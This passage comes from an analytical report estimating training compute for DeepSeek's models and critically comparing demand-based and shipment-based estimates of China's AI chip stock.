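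In June 2026 a group that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro (trained the finished model further) on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) and *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) both rely on the Shenzhen government for the claim, so they count as one source.

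Better evidence came in July from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a member of the group. It gives timings for training V4-Pro on CloudMatrix 384. The institute was reporting on its own work, but the timings are detailed enough for others to check.

With the public software, the chips reached 11.67% of their peak arithmetic speed. The engineers raised this to 34.22% by changing how they divided the model among chips, moving some work to CPUs and rewriting slow routines.

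Before the changes, communication took 52% of the chips' running time, but expert traffic accounted for only 7.6%. Most of the rest was for combining partial results and passing data between groups of layers. On DeepSeek's H800s, by contrast, expert traffic was probably the largest item in decode.

Sparse attention took about a quarter of the computing time, more than a FLOP count would suggest and more than the main matrix multiplications of the dense and expert layers combined. Attention accounts for only 18% of the arithmetic in V4-Pro's decode at 5,000 tokens. The sparse-attention routines spent most of their time moving scattered cache entries, and their vector units were busy less than 10% of the time.

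The institute trained the model on extra text and about 10,000 worked examples in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. V4-Pro's average score on tests in that field rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. Pre-training a model from scratch takes vastly more computation than this. DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on the 950 series in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

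### Better software and scarce chips

DeepSeek's researchers estimated that a 910C delivered 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. A few months later, Huawei measured about 90% with R1. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

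Huawei's chip production limits how much better software can help. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck, a tighter constraint than the processor dies made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Huawei has since developed its own memory for the 950 series, but World Journal reports that Goldman Sachs still lists memory yields and advanced chip production among the things to watch in 2027.

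Reported plans for 2026 were about 600,000 910Cs, according to TrendForce, and about 750,000 950PRs, which Tom's Hardware expected to fall short of demand. Using the table's conversion rates:

- By arithmetic, 600,000 × 0.75 + 750,000 × 0.39 = about 740,000 H100-equivalents.
- By memory bandwidth, 600,000 × 0.97 + 750,000 × 0.42 = about 900,000.

Even if Huawei met both targets, a year's output of its chips would have less total arithmetic throughput than the 890,000 H200s that the American export cap might allow, and about 70% of their memory bandwidth.

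DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews. They would equal 83,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 194,000 in bandwidth. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's own site at Horinger, in the same region, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI says this is because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work, even though China has plenty of energy.

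## From activated parameters to the cost of a training run

The computation for a training run depends mainly on the model's activated parameters and the number of tokens in its training text. DeepSeek publishes both for its main models. It also published the chip-hours for V3, which can be used to calibrate estimates for the others.

### Six operations per activated parameter

In pre-training, a model reads text and predicts each next token. The forward pass, which computes the predictions, takes 2 FLOP per activated parameter, as in serving. The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. For every weight matrix, it needs two multiplications as large as the forward one. One passes the error down to the layer below, and the other gives the correction for the matrix itself. This adds 4 FLOP per parameter:

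Training FLOP ≈ 6 × activated parameters × training tokens

An expert that the router skips has no effect on a token's prediction, so it needs no arithmetic in either pass.

The rule leaves out attention between tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for it by adding the term 12 × layers × vector length × sequence length, which is small for sequences of 4,096 tokens. For V3, the rule gives 222 billion FLOP per training token, while Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion. For the dense model Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 2,430 billion and they count 2,448 billion.

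The rule also omits the parameter update in each step, but that update took only 0.29 seconds of V3's 20-second steps. The token count leaves out any work that engineers repeat after a fault.

### Calibrating the rule on V3

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion activated parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training.

- **Arithmetic:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
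- **Chip time:** 2.788 million hours × 3,600 = 10 billion seconds
- **Rate:** 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 10 billion = about 327 trillion FLOP per second per chip

A speed of 327 trillion FLOP per second per chip is a sixth of the H800's peak in FP8 and a third of its peak in BF16. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is 96% of the published total and leaves about 120,000 chip-hours for the later stages. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip is higher than 327 trillion because they count attention and leave out the later stages. The chips spent about a tenth of each step waiting for work from other chips.

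*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) comes close with general scaling formulas, which give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3.

Three other developers have published enough data to repeat the calculation. The programmer Willison gives the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B in *deepseek v3*. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives them for Apertus-70B, a dense Swiss model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first open model from the AI company Reflection, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days.

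| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Apertus-70B | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | H800 | H100 | H200 | GB300 |
| Activated parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 70 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion | about 15 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| FLOP by the rule | 3.3 × 10^24 | 36 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 30.8 million | about 6 million | 3.23 million |
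| FLOP per second per chip | 327 trillion | 328 trillion | 292 trillion | 287 trillion |

The first three chips have nearly the same peak speed, and their achieved rates differ by only about 12%, although one model is sparse and two are dense. A GB300 has more than twice the peak speed of an H800, but each GB300 did less arithmetic per second in Beam's training. Converting Beam's GB300s into H100-equivalents would therefore overstate the run's FLOP more than twofold.

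The agreement among the first three also bears on whether DeepSeek reported its hours honestly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* multiplies V3's hours by 1.5 because Chinese labs have an incentive to understate their compute. That would lower V3's rate to 218 trillion, well below what Meta and the Swiss team achieved. DeepSeek could have been that much less efficient, but its published hours already give a rate similar to theirs.

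Using the rule in reverse, to estimate tokens from chip-hours, is riskier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which activates about 5 billion parameters. At V3's rate, those hours would be enough to train on about 82 trillion tokens, 2.5 times V4-Pro's total. Either the hours include a lot of work after pre-training, or training a model this sparse uses chips inefficiently.

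### Estimates for V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek has not published chip-hours for its newer models, so the next table applies V3's rate to them, along with the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activated parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
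| FLOP by the rule | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| H800-hours | 2.8 million (published) | 2.1 million | 8.2 million | 3.7 million |
| Days on 2,048 H800s | 57 | 43 | 168 | 75 |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $4.2 million | $16.5 million | $7.3 million |

For V4.1-Flash, the relevant count is the 16 billion parameters activated during decode, because in training the model must predict the next token at every position.

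The rule could become inaccurate for longer training sequences, because attention takes more work per token as sequences grow. V3's attention needed roughly 30 billion BF16 operations per training token. These took as long as 60 billion FP8 operations, adding 27% to the 222 billion needed for the parameters. The calibrated rate already includes this attention work.

We can use the formulas that reproduced V4's published ratios to estimate how much attention adds to the rest of the arithmetic in the newer models. The estimates assume that the average token has half the sequence as context and that the backward pass triples attention's arithmetic, as it does the rest. For sequences of 64,000 tokens, attention adds 27% in V4-Pro and 23% in V4.1-Flash, about the same as in V3. For sequences of a million tokens, it adds 117% in V4-Pro and 62% in V4.1-Flash.

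According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the first 34 trillion tokens were in sequences of 64,000 and the last 11 trillion in sequences of a million. Attention then adds 32% on average, which raises the estimate by only 4%. *DeepSeek-V4* says sequence length grew from 4,000 tokens to a million but doesn't give the number of tokens at each length. If a quarter of V4-Pro's tokens were in million-token sequences, its estimate would rise by about 18%. The true increases are probably smaller, because a sequence contains many separate documents and a token attends only to tokens in its own document.

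V4's extra connections between layers also lengthened the main part of each training step by up to 6.7%. When training became unstable, DeepSeek switched for short periods to a method that chose each token's experts in advance with slightly older parameters. This method took about 20% more time.

If we combine the lowest rate in the table of four runs with the longer sequences and the 6.7%, V4-Pro needs up to about 12 million H800-hours and V4.1-Flash up to about 4.6 million. The FLOP estimates are more certain than the hours, which depend on the chip and the software. Pre-training V4-Pro on Huawei's 910C would take about 31 million chip-hours at 12% of peak, which the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reached before tuning, and 10.5 million at 34%, which it reached afterwards. These figures assume that both percentages refer to the BF16 peak.

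The number format could also change the hours needed. V4's base models use FP8, as V3 does, so V3's rate is a fair guide to theirs. A developer who pre-trains in FP4 on chips that support it might need fewer hours for the same FLOP.

### Effective compute in V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model, the version before post-training, is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the rule, V4.1-Flash took 45% as much arithmetic to train as V4-Pro. If the two models are equally good, each FLOP with DeepSeek's newer methods was equivalent to 2.2 FLOP with V4's methods. The chips performed 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V4.1-Flash, so its effective compute would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with V4's methods.

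The figure of 2.2 holds only if the two base models are comparable. DeepSeek tested both on the same 16 text benchmarks, and V4-Pro scored higher than V4.1-Flash on 12 of them. V4.1-Flash scored below V4-Flash on four of the 16.

The scores also allow a finer estimate of how much compute V4's methods would have needed to match V4.1-Flash. V4-Flash and V4-Pro used nearly the same methods at 2.5 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the gap between their scores indicates how much a score rises with compute. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, and V4.1-Flash's score lies a fraction f of the way from V4-Flash's to V4-Pro's, the compute needed is 2.5 × 3.9^f × 10^24 FLOP.

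| Test | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro | Effective compute of V4.1-Flash (10^24 FLOP) | Gain per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 44.7 | 45.2 | 51.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| MultiLoKo (knowledge across languages) | 42.6 | 45.5 | 50.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.4 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
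| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.7 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 46.5 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 | over 9.7 | over 2.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 | over 9.7 | over 2.2 |

Two models are too few to determine a curve, so the decimals mean little, but the spread across tasks is still informative. V4.1-Flash's training was worth more than V4-Pro's on programming but about half as much on factual recall, probably because V4-Pro has three times as many backbone parameters in which to store facts.

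DeepSeek's other evidence is a test on private material: internal documents, its own code and academic texts. The test measures how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, and fewer bits mean better predictions. V4.1-Flash did best on every set, and DeepSeek reports gains of 5–10% on held-out evaluations. A model can't have memorised private text, so scores on this test are harder to inflate than scores on a public benchmark. But the material comes from DeepSeek's own daily work, and V4.1-Flash's training data has more recent code than V4's, so the test may favour the newer model.

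Reflection's tests of its model, Beam, show the same problem outside DeepSeek. Beam's pre-training used a third as many FLOP as V4-Pro's. Its base model scores about the same as V4-Pro's on MMLU-Pro (72.6 against 73.5) and far higher on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition (63.7 against 1.9). No plausible gain in efficiency explains the AIME result. Reflection tested Beam after an extra stage of training on mathematics, code and agent tasks, and didn't always use the same test settings for both models. Reflection also ran private tests, on which Beam scored higher.

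The usual pace of such gains is also uncertain. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash four and a half months after V4. At Epoch AI's pace, that would bring about a 1.5-fold gain, or 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold across the range. If "comparable" is taken at face value, DeepSeek's gain was 2.2-fold, equivalent to eightfold over a full year. Most rows of the table show a smaller gain, and several are close to the usual pace. Release dates also give only a rough measure of the time between two sets of methods, because DeepSeek may have finished training V4-Pro months before it published the model.

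### Reinforcement learning generates tokens

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to many tasks, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The chips have to generate tokens before they can train on them, and the serving formulas apply to that generation.

At the rates DeepSeek achieved, generating an output token with V3 or R1 took 0.54 ms of H800 time in the live service, and training on a token takes about 0.68 ms (222 billion ÷ 327 trillion). Generating a token and then training on it therefore takes about 1.2 ms, 1.8 times as long as pre-training on a token.

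*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the chip time for R1, which started from V3's base model:

- R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone: 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours
- R1 itself: the same chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours
- data for the supervised part of the training: 5,000 chip-hours

The total of 147,000 hours is about 5% of V3's. At 1.2 ms per token, R1-Zero's share would be enough to process about 300 billion tokens, 2% of the number used to pre-train V3.

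Since then, reinforcement learning has grown much faster than pre-training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 258,000 H800-hours for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks to train Beam on agent tasks. That is about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pre-training took. An estimate based only on Beam's activated parameters and training tokens would be accurate for pre-training but would leave out two-thirds of the total chip-hours.

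Most of those chips were generating tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU, while V3's 0.54 and 0.68 ms would suggest about 0.8. Agent tasks probably explain much of the difference, because the model rereads long contexts and waits for tools between steps.

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash kept improving with more reinforcement learning, and that training needed millions of simultaneous sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run their code. It doesn't report the chip-hours for this stage. If V4.1-Flash needed reinforcement learning in the same proportion to pre-training as Beam, that would add about 8 million H800-hours to the 3.7 million for pre-training.

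### Experiments

Developers also train many models they never release, to test designs, data and settings before the final run. DeepSeek says a "scaling ladder" of runs with different model sizes and amounts of data guided V4.1-Flash's training. For R1, engineers first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and the 147,000 hours don't include that work.

The best-known estimate of how much compute goes to experiments is Epoch AI's for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Less than half of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and unreleased models.

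Small projects can have a similar balance. *DeepLoop* (2026), an academic paper on models that run the same layers several times, discloses about 3,700 H200-hours for its reported results and about 7,000 for unreported exploratory runs, so the reported results took about a third of the total. An academic project of this size is weak evidence about a company's budget, but few papers disclose the compute used for unpublished runs.

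ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China allots about 50 million H100-equivalent hours a year to research outside production runs, alongside a training total of about 298 million. Research's share is much smaller than in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, partly because ChinaTalk counts some tests and failed runs as production. ChinaTalk calls its method imprecise, and no Chinese developer has published a figure that could confirm the split.

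### Why the final run gives only a minimum

A FLOP estimate can be converted to chip-hours, but working out the number of chips also requires the length of the run, which developers often keep secret. V4-Pro's 8.2 million H800-hours could be 2,048 chips running for 168 days or 8,000 chips running for 43 days.

A developer's release dates limit how long its training runs could have taken. DeepSeek released V4 about 16 months after V3. In that time, 2,048 H800s could have delivered 24 million chip-hours, more than twice the 10.4 million that V4-Pro and V4-Flash needed together. The same chips could have trained V4.1-Flash in a little over half of the four and a half months after V4. So DeepSeek could have pre-trained all three models on a cluster no larger than V3's. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed the network of that cluster for up to 16,384 GPUs but deployed just over 2,000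 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

V4.1-Flash's pre-training alone needs at least 1,100 H800s to finish within those four and a half months. Adding reinforcement learning, in the same proportion to pre-training as for Beam, raises the minimum to about 3,500. If experiments took as many GPU-hours as those two stages together, the minimum would be 7,000, and DeepSeek also had to serve its users during that time.

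## China's chip stock estimated from tokens and from shipments

Outsiders usually have to estimate a single company's compute from its tokens or training runs, but for a whole country they can also count the chips supplied. In April 2026, two ChinaTalk writers each used one of these methods to estimate China's chip stock, and compared results only when they had finished. Aqib Zakaria added up legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and chips rented abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Nick Corvino added up the workloads of China's AI services and laboratories, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Corvino's article gives Zakaria's count as 2.7 million, and a follow-up, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, gives the two estimates as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million.

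The match is impressive only if the two methods could easily have disagreed. The workload estimate could easily have come out differently, but mostly because it depends on one number that nobody has measured.

### From workloads to chips

Corvino first estimates how many chips running around the clock it would take to serve all of China's inference, then allows for idle chips.

| Step | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
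|---|---|---|
| Inference, running continuously | Sum of all workloads | 237,000 |
| Installed inference chips | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Training cluster | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed base | Inference chips + training cluster | about 558,000 |
| All of China's chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55%, the midpoint of a 40–70% range, allows for quiet nights, spare capacity for busy periods and pauses between requests. The figure of 2,336 hours is based on the assumption that a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation. The 20% applies to the whole fleet, which also includes chips in transit, clusters being set up, reserve chips and training hardware idle between runs.

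Companies that buy tokens for their own software are the largest inference category, at 50,000 H100-equivalents. Surveillance, military and industrial systems use 45,000, and the recommendation systems of apps such as Douyin use 30,000. Corvino is least confident in the 45,000 figure.

### Dividing by 20%

Corvino gives a plausible range of 10–30% for whole-fleet use. The estimate is 5.6 million H100-equivalents at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. One percentage point changes the estimate by about 140,000 near the central value and by about 500,000 between 10% and 11%. The published range of estimates also holds the 55% fixed. If both figures vary over their ranges, the estimate runs from 1.6 million to 7.2 million.

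Dividing the 558,000 by a whole-fleet use of 20% also allows for the same idle time twice. Corvino defines whole-fleet use as the share of all the chips China ever bought that are running at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for eight months of the year.

Inference keeps 237,000 chips busy, and training keeps another 34,000 busy on average over the year (298 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours). The table divides both figures by the same three values.

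| Whole-fleet use | From 558,000 installed chips, as published | From 271,000 busy chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Applying the definition consistently halves the published central estimate and implies that a fleet of 2.8 million chips would be busy less than 10% of the time. The published calculation would hold if the 20% were the share of China's chips that are installed and in service. That would leave four out of five chips in boxes, unfinished data centres or reserve, which is hard to believe when companies are smuggling chips and renting them abroad.

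The agreement between the two totals therefore proves little. Zakaria's range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, and the published method gives a result inside it for any whole-fleet use between 12% and 31%, almost the entire range that Corvino considered plausible. Measuring whole-fleet use also requires knowing the size of the fleet, so a figure from conversations with experts probably rests on their own guesses about the total. Corvino concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

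The totals also cover different chips. Zakaria's total includes about a million chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Corvino's last step is about chips China has bought. Without the rented chips, the supply count is 1.8 million.

### How many tokens a chip produces in an hour

Corvino converts business use into chips by assuming 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, or 222 per second. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. If each used only the minimum, together they used 290 trillion tokens a year, or 33 billion an hour, which takes 41,000 H100s. Corvino then scales this up by judgement to cover the other American providers and takes 40% of the result as the estimate for China.

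DeepSeek's fleet was much faster than Corvino's rate on its published day in February 2025. Each H800 produced an average of 3.9 million output tokens per hour, counting prefill chips in the fleet. Adding the input tokens that the chips computed raises the average to 10 million, and adding cached input raises it to 17.8 million. If OpenAI's figures include input, as usage figures normally do, 17.8 million is the closest comparison, and it is 22 times Corvino's rate. DeepSeek's average already includes quiet hours, which Corvino allows for separately with the 55%.

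The next table changes the rate for business use only and leaves every other step as published.

| Tokens per H100-hour | Chips for business use | All inference, running continuously | China's chips at 20% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 100,000 | 287,000 | 3.2 million |
| 0.8 million (ChinaTalk) | 50,000 | 237,000 | 2.8 million |
| 3.9 million | 10,000 | 197,000 | 2.4 million |
| 17.8 million | 2,000 | 189,000 | 2.4 million |

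A rate 22 times as high lowers the total by only about 15%, because most of the estimate doesn't depend on the rate. Corvino estimated the surveillance and recommendation systems directly in H100-equivalents and derived training from chip-hours. The rest of the inference total is 162,000 H100-equivalents. If all of that were text converted at 0.8 million tokens, a rate of 3.9 million would lower the final figure to 1.6 million. The true effect should be smaller, because that remainder includes video generation.

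The estimate also uses different rates for casual users and businesses. Corvino gives 300 million casual users about 1,000 tokens a day each and says they need about 1,000 H100-equivalents. That is 12.5 million tokens per chip-hour, 16 times the rate for businesses. At the business rate of 0.8 million, casual users would need about 15,600 H100-equivalents. Short chats do take less chip time per token than long business documents, but the article doesn't justify a 16-fold difference.

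Chinese services on average probably produce fewer tokens per chip than DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek ran thousands of chips together and gave each user only 20–22 tokens per second. Chinese services averaged 78 in August 2026, up from 38 in 2025, according to monitoring by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute linked to the industry ministry. Faster output for each user means smaller batches and therefore more chip time per token. ITHome's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026) summarises the monitoring report, which also found that some platforms ran the same model at nearly twice the speed of others.

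Small installations process even fewer tokens per chip. In SemiAnalysis' tests of R1 at 30 tokens per second for each user, an H100 processed about 0.4 million tokens an hour and an H200 about 5 million, so Corvino's 0.8 million is reasonable for a company that runs a large model on a few H100 servers. Newer models and higher cache rates increase the number of tokens per chip. V4.1-Flash can need as little as a sixteenth of the chip time that Kimi K3 needs per output token, so the national rate depends heavily on which models people use.

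### Official token counts

Chinese agencies publish the number of tokens that the country's models process, which looks like it could replace most of these assumptions. According to People's Daily's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), the National Data Administration counted 21.1 quadrillion tokens in 2025, an average of 58 trillion a day. Daily use was 100 billion at the beginning of 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion by late March 2026. Zhang (2026) notes in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* that no independent data was immediately available to verify such figures.

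Figures for daily token use in June 2026 differ widely. CAICT puts it at about 500 trillion, nearly four times December's level. The CCID research institute, also linked to the industry ministry, puts it at over 175 trillion, according to ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026). Daily use grew by about 40% in the first quarter. Another quarter at that pace would give about 200 trillion in June, close to CCID's figure. To reach CAICT's figure, use would have had to grow 3.6-fold in three months.

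Cached tokens might explain the gap. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) attributes part of the demand to agents, and a service can read most of their input from a cache. If CAICT counts cached tokens and CCID doesn't, their figures would agree with 65% of all tokens coming from the cache. That share was 44% on the day for which DeepSeek published data, and it must be higher for agents. Neither ITHome article defines a token call, so this explanation is a guess.

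The next table shows how many H100s would have to run continuously to process these volumes.

| Tokens per day | At 0.8 million per H100-hour | At 3.9 million | At 17.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 trillion (March) | 7.3 million | 1.5 million | 330,000 |
| 175 trillion (June, CCID) | 9.1 million | 1.9 million | 410,000 |
| 500 trillion (June, CAICT) | 26 million | 5.4 million | 1.2 million |

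A reader commenting on ChinaTalk cited the 7.3 million figure as an objection to the demand estimate, and the objection is strong. At Corvino's rate for businesses, 237,000 chips could process only 4.6 trillion tokens a day, about 3% of the official volume for March. The 26 million figure exceeds the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted worldwide when the articles appeared. Either the official counts are far too high or the average chip processes far more than 0.8 million tokens an hour. Faster processing is the more likely explanation, given what DeepSeek achieved with an older model.

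The middle column uses DeepSeek's output rate because people often quote it, but applying that rate to a total that includes input tokens would overstate the number of chips by a factor of more than four. Even with the right column, the two counts for June differ by a factor of three, about as much as the range of ChinaTalk's demand estimate.

### Counting shipments

The supply estimate does not depend on tokens or utilisation. Zakaria adds up four sources, each with its own range.

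| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed but would be 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. Huawei made 78% of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Zakaria converts those chips at their rated speed. If the 910C instead has 60% of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers estimated, the domestic total would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents lower. The count also includes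 chips that have since failed.

The range for the total comes from adding the four lower ends and the four upper ends, which would be right only if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual rule for combining them gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. Some errors are probably linked, since tighter enforcement against smuggling pushes companies towards renting, but errors linked in this way also partly cancel.

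Rented chips are the largest item and the least certain. Zakaria's figure comes from a simulation that combines reported data-centre projects, above all a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, with a multiplier for unreported projects. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100-equivalents. It would take about 30 such deals to reach a million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the rented total between 670,000 and 9 million, with the lower end more likely.

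Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs, though Zakaria doubts this because of the delay between China and the data centres. In a training run, the chips exchange data mainly with each other, so the engineers who supervise them can be far away. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their newest models in Southeast Asia.

### Smuggled chips

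Zakaria's smuggling figure combines an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 with a simulation for 2025, which has a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The simulation gave 240,000 before prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion, so that case raised the 2025 estimate by 30%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two models of the same chips, one based on their diversion from legitimate supply chains and the other on the market where they appear in China.

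The diversion model starts from cases in indictments and press reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI discounts this total for allegations that may be false or overstated and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected cases, using a median detection rate of 25% (range 10–80%). This gives 530,000 H100-equivalents (180,000 to 1.6 million).

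The resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, based on journalists' interviews with dealers. It adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median is 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI takes a weighted average of random draws from the two models, with more weight on the diversion model, for which it has specific cases.

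The estimate depends most on the detection rate, and the evidence for that rate is thin. Epoch AI bases it partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. If 80% of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents is accurate, a detection rate of 80% implies that 280,000 were smuggled and a rate of 10% implies 2.3 million, before the discounts for individual cases. The models are not fully independent, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of reports.

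Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree more about how powerful the chips were than about how many there were. Epoch AI counts 466,000 chips, 23% more than the 378,000 in the earlier estimates, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% higher because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation. Using Epoch AI's median in Zakaria's table would raise the supply total to about 3.05 million.

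Customs records provide a separate check on part of the flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of value to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This makes the lowest end of the smuggling range less plausible. However, the records cover only one route, and some of these servers may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases.

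### Newer counts and official capacity

The Chinese government also reports the country's total AI computing capacity in EFLOPS, or quintillions of operations per second. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives the official FP16 capacity at the end of June 2026 as 2,185 EFLOPS. The table converts this and two other official figures to H100 equivalents, using the value of 989 trillion FP16 operations per second for an H100 from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The table's first figure comes from *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) and its last from *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 Chasa, 2026).

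| Date | Official capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.6 million |

These figures presumably cover only data centres in China. Zakaria counts 1.8 million chips inside the country with smuggled chips and 1.4 million without them, so the official 1.6 million for the end of 2025 is within about 20% of either. The official figure supports the supply estimate better than the demand estimate does, because it doesn't depend on a guess about utilisation. But it can't show whether operators declare smuggled chips, which is the main thing an outsider would want to learn from it.

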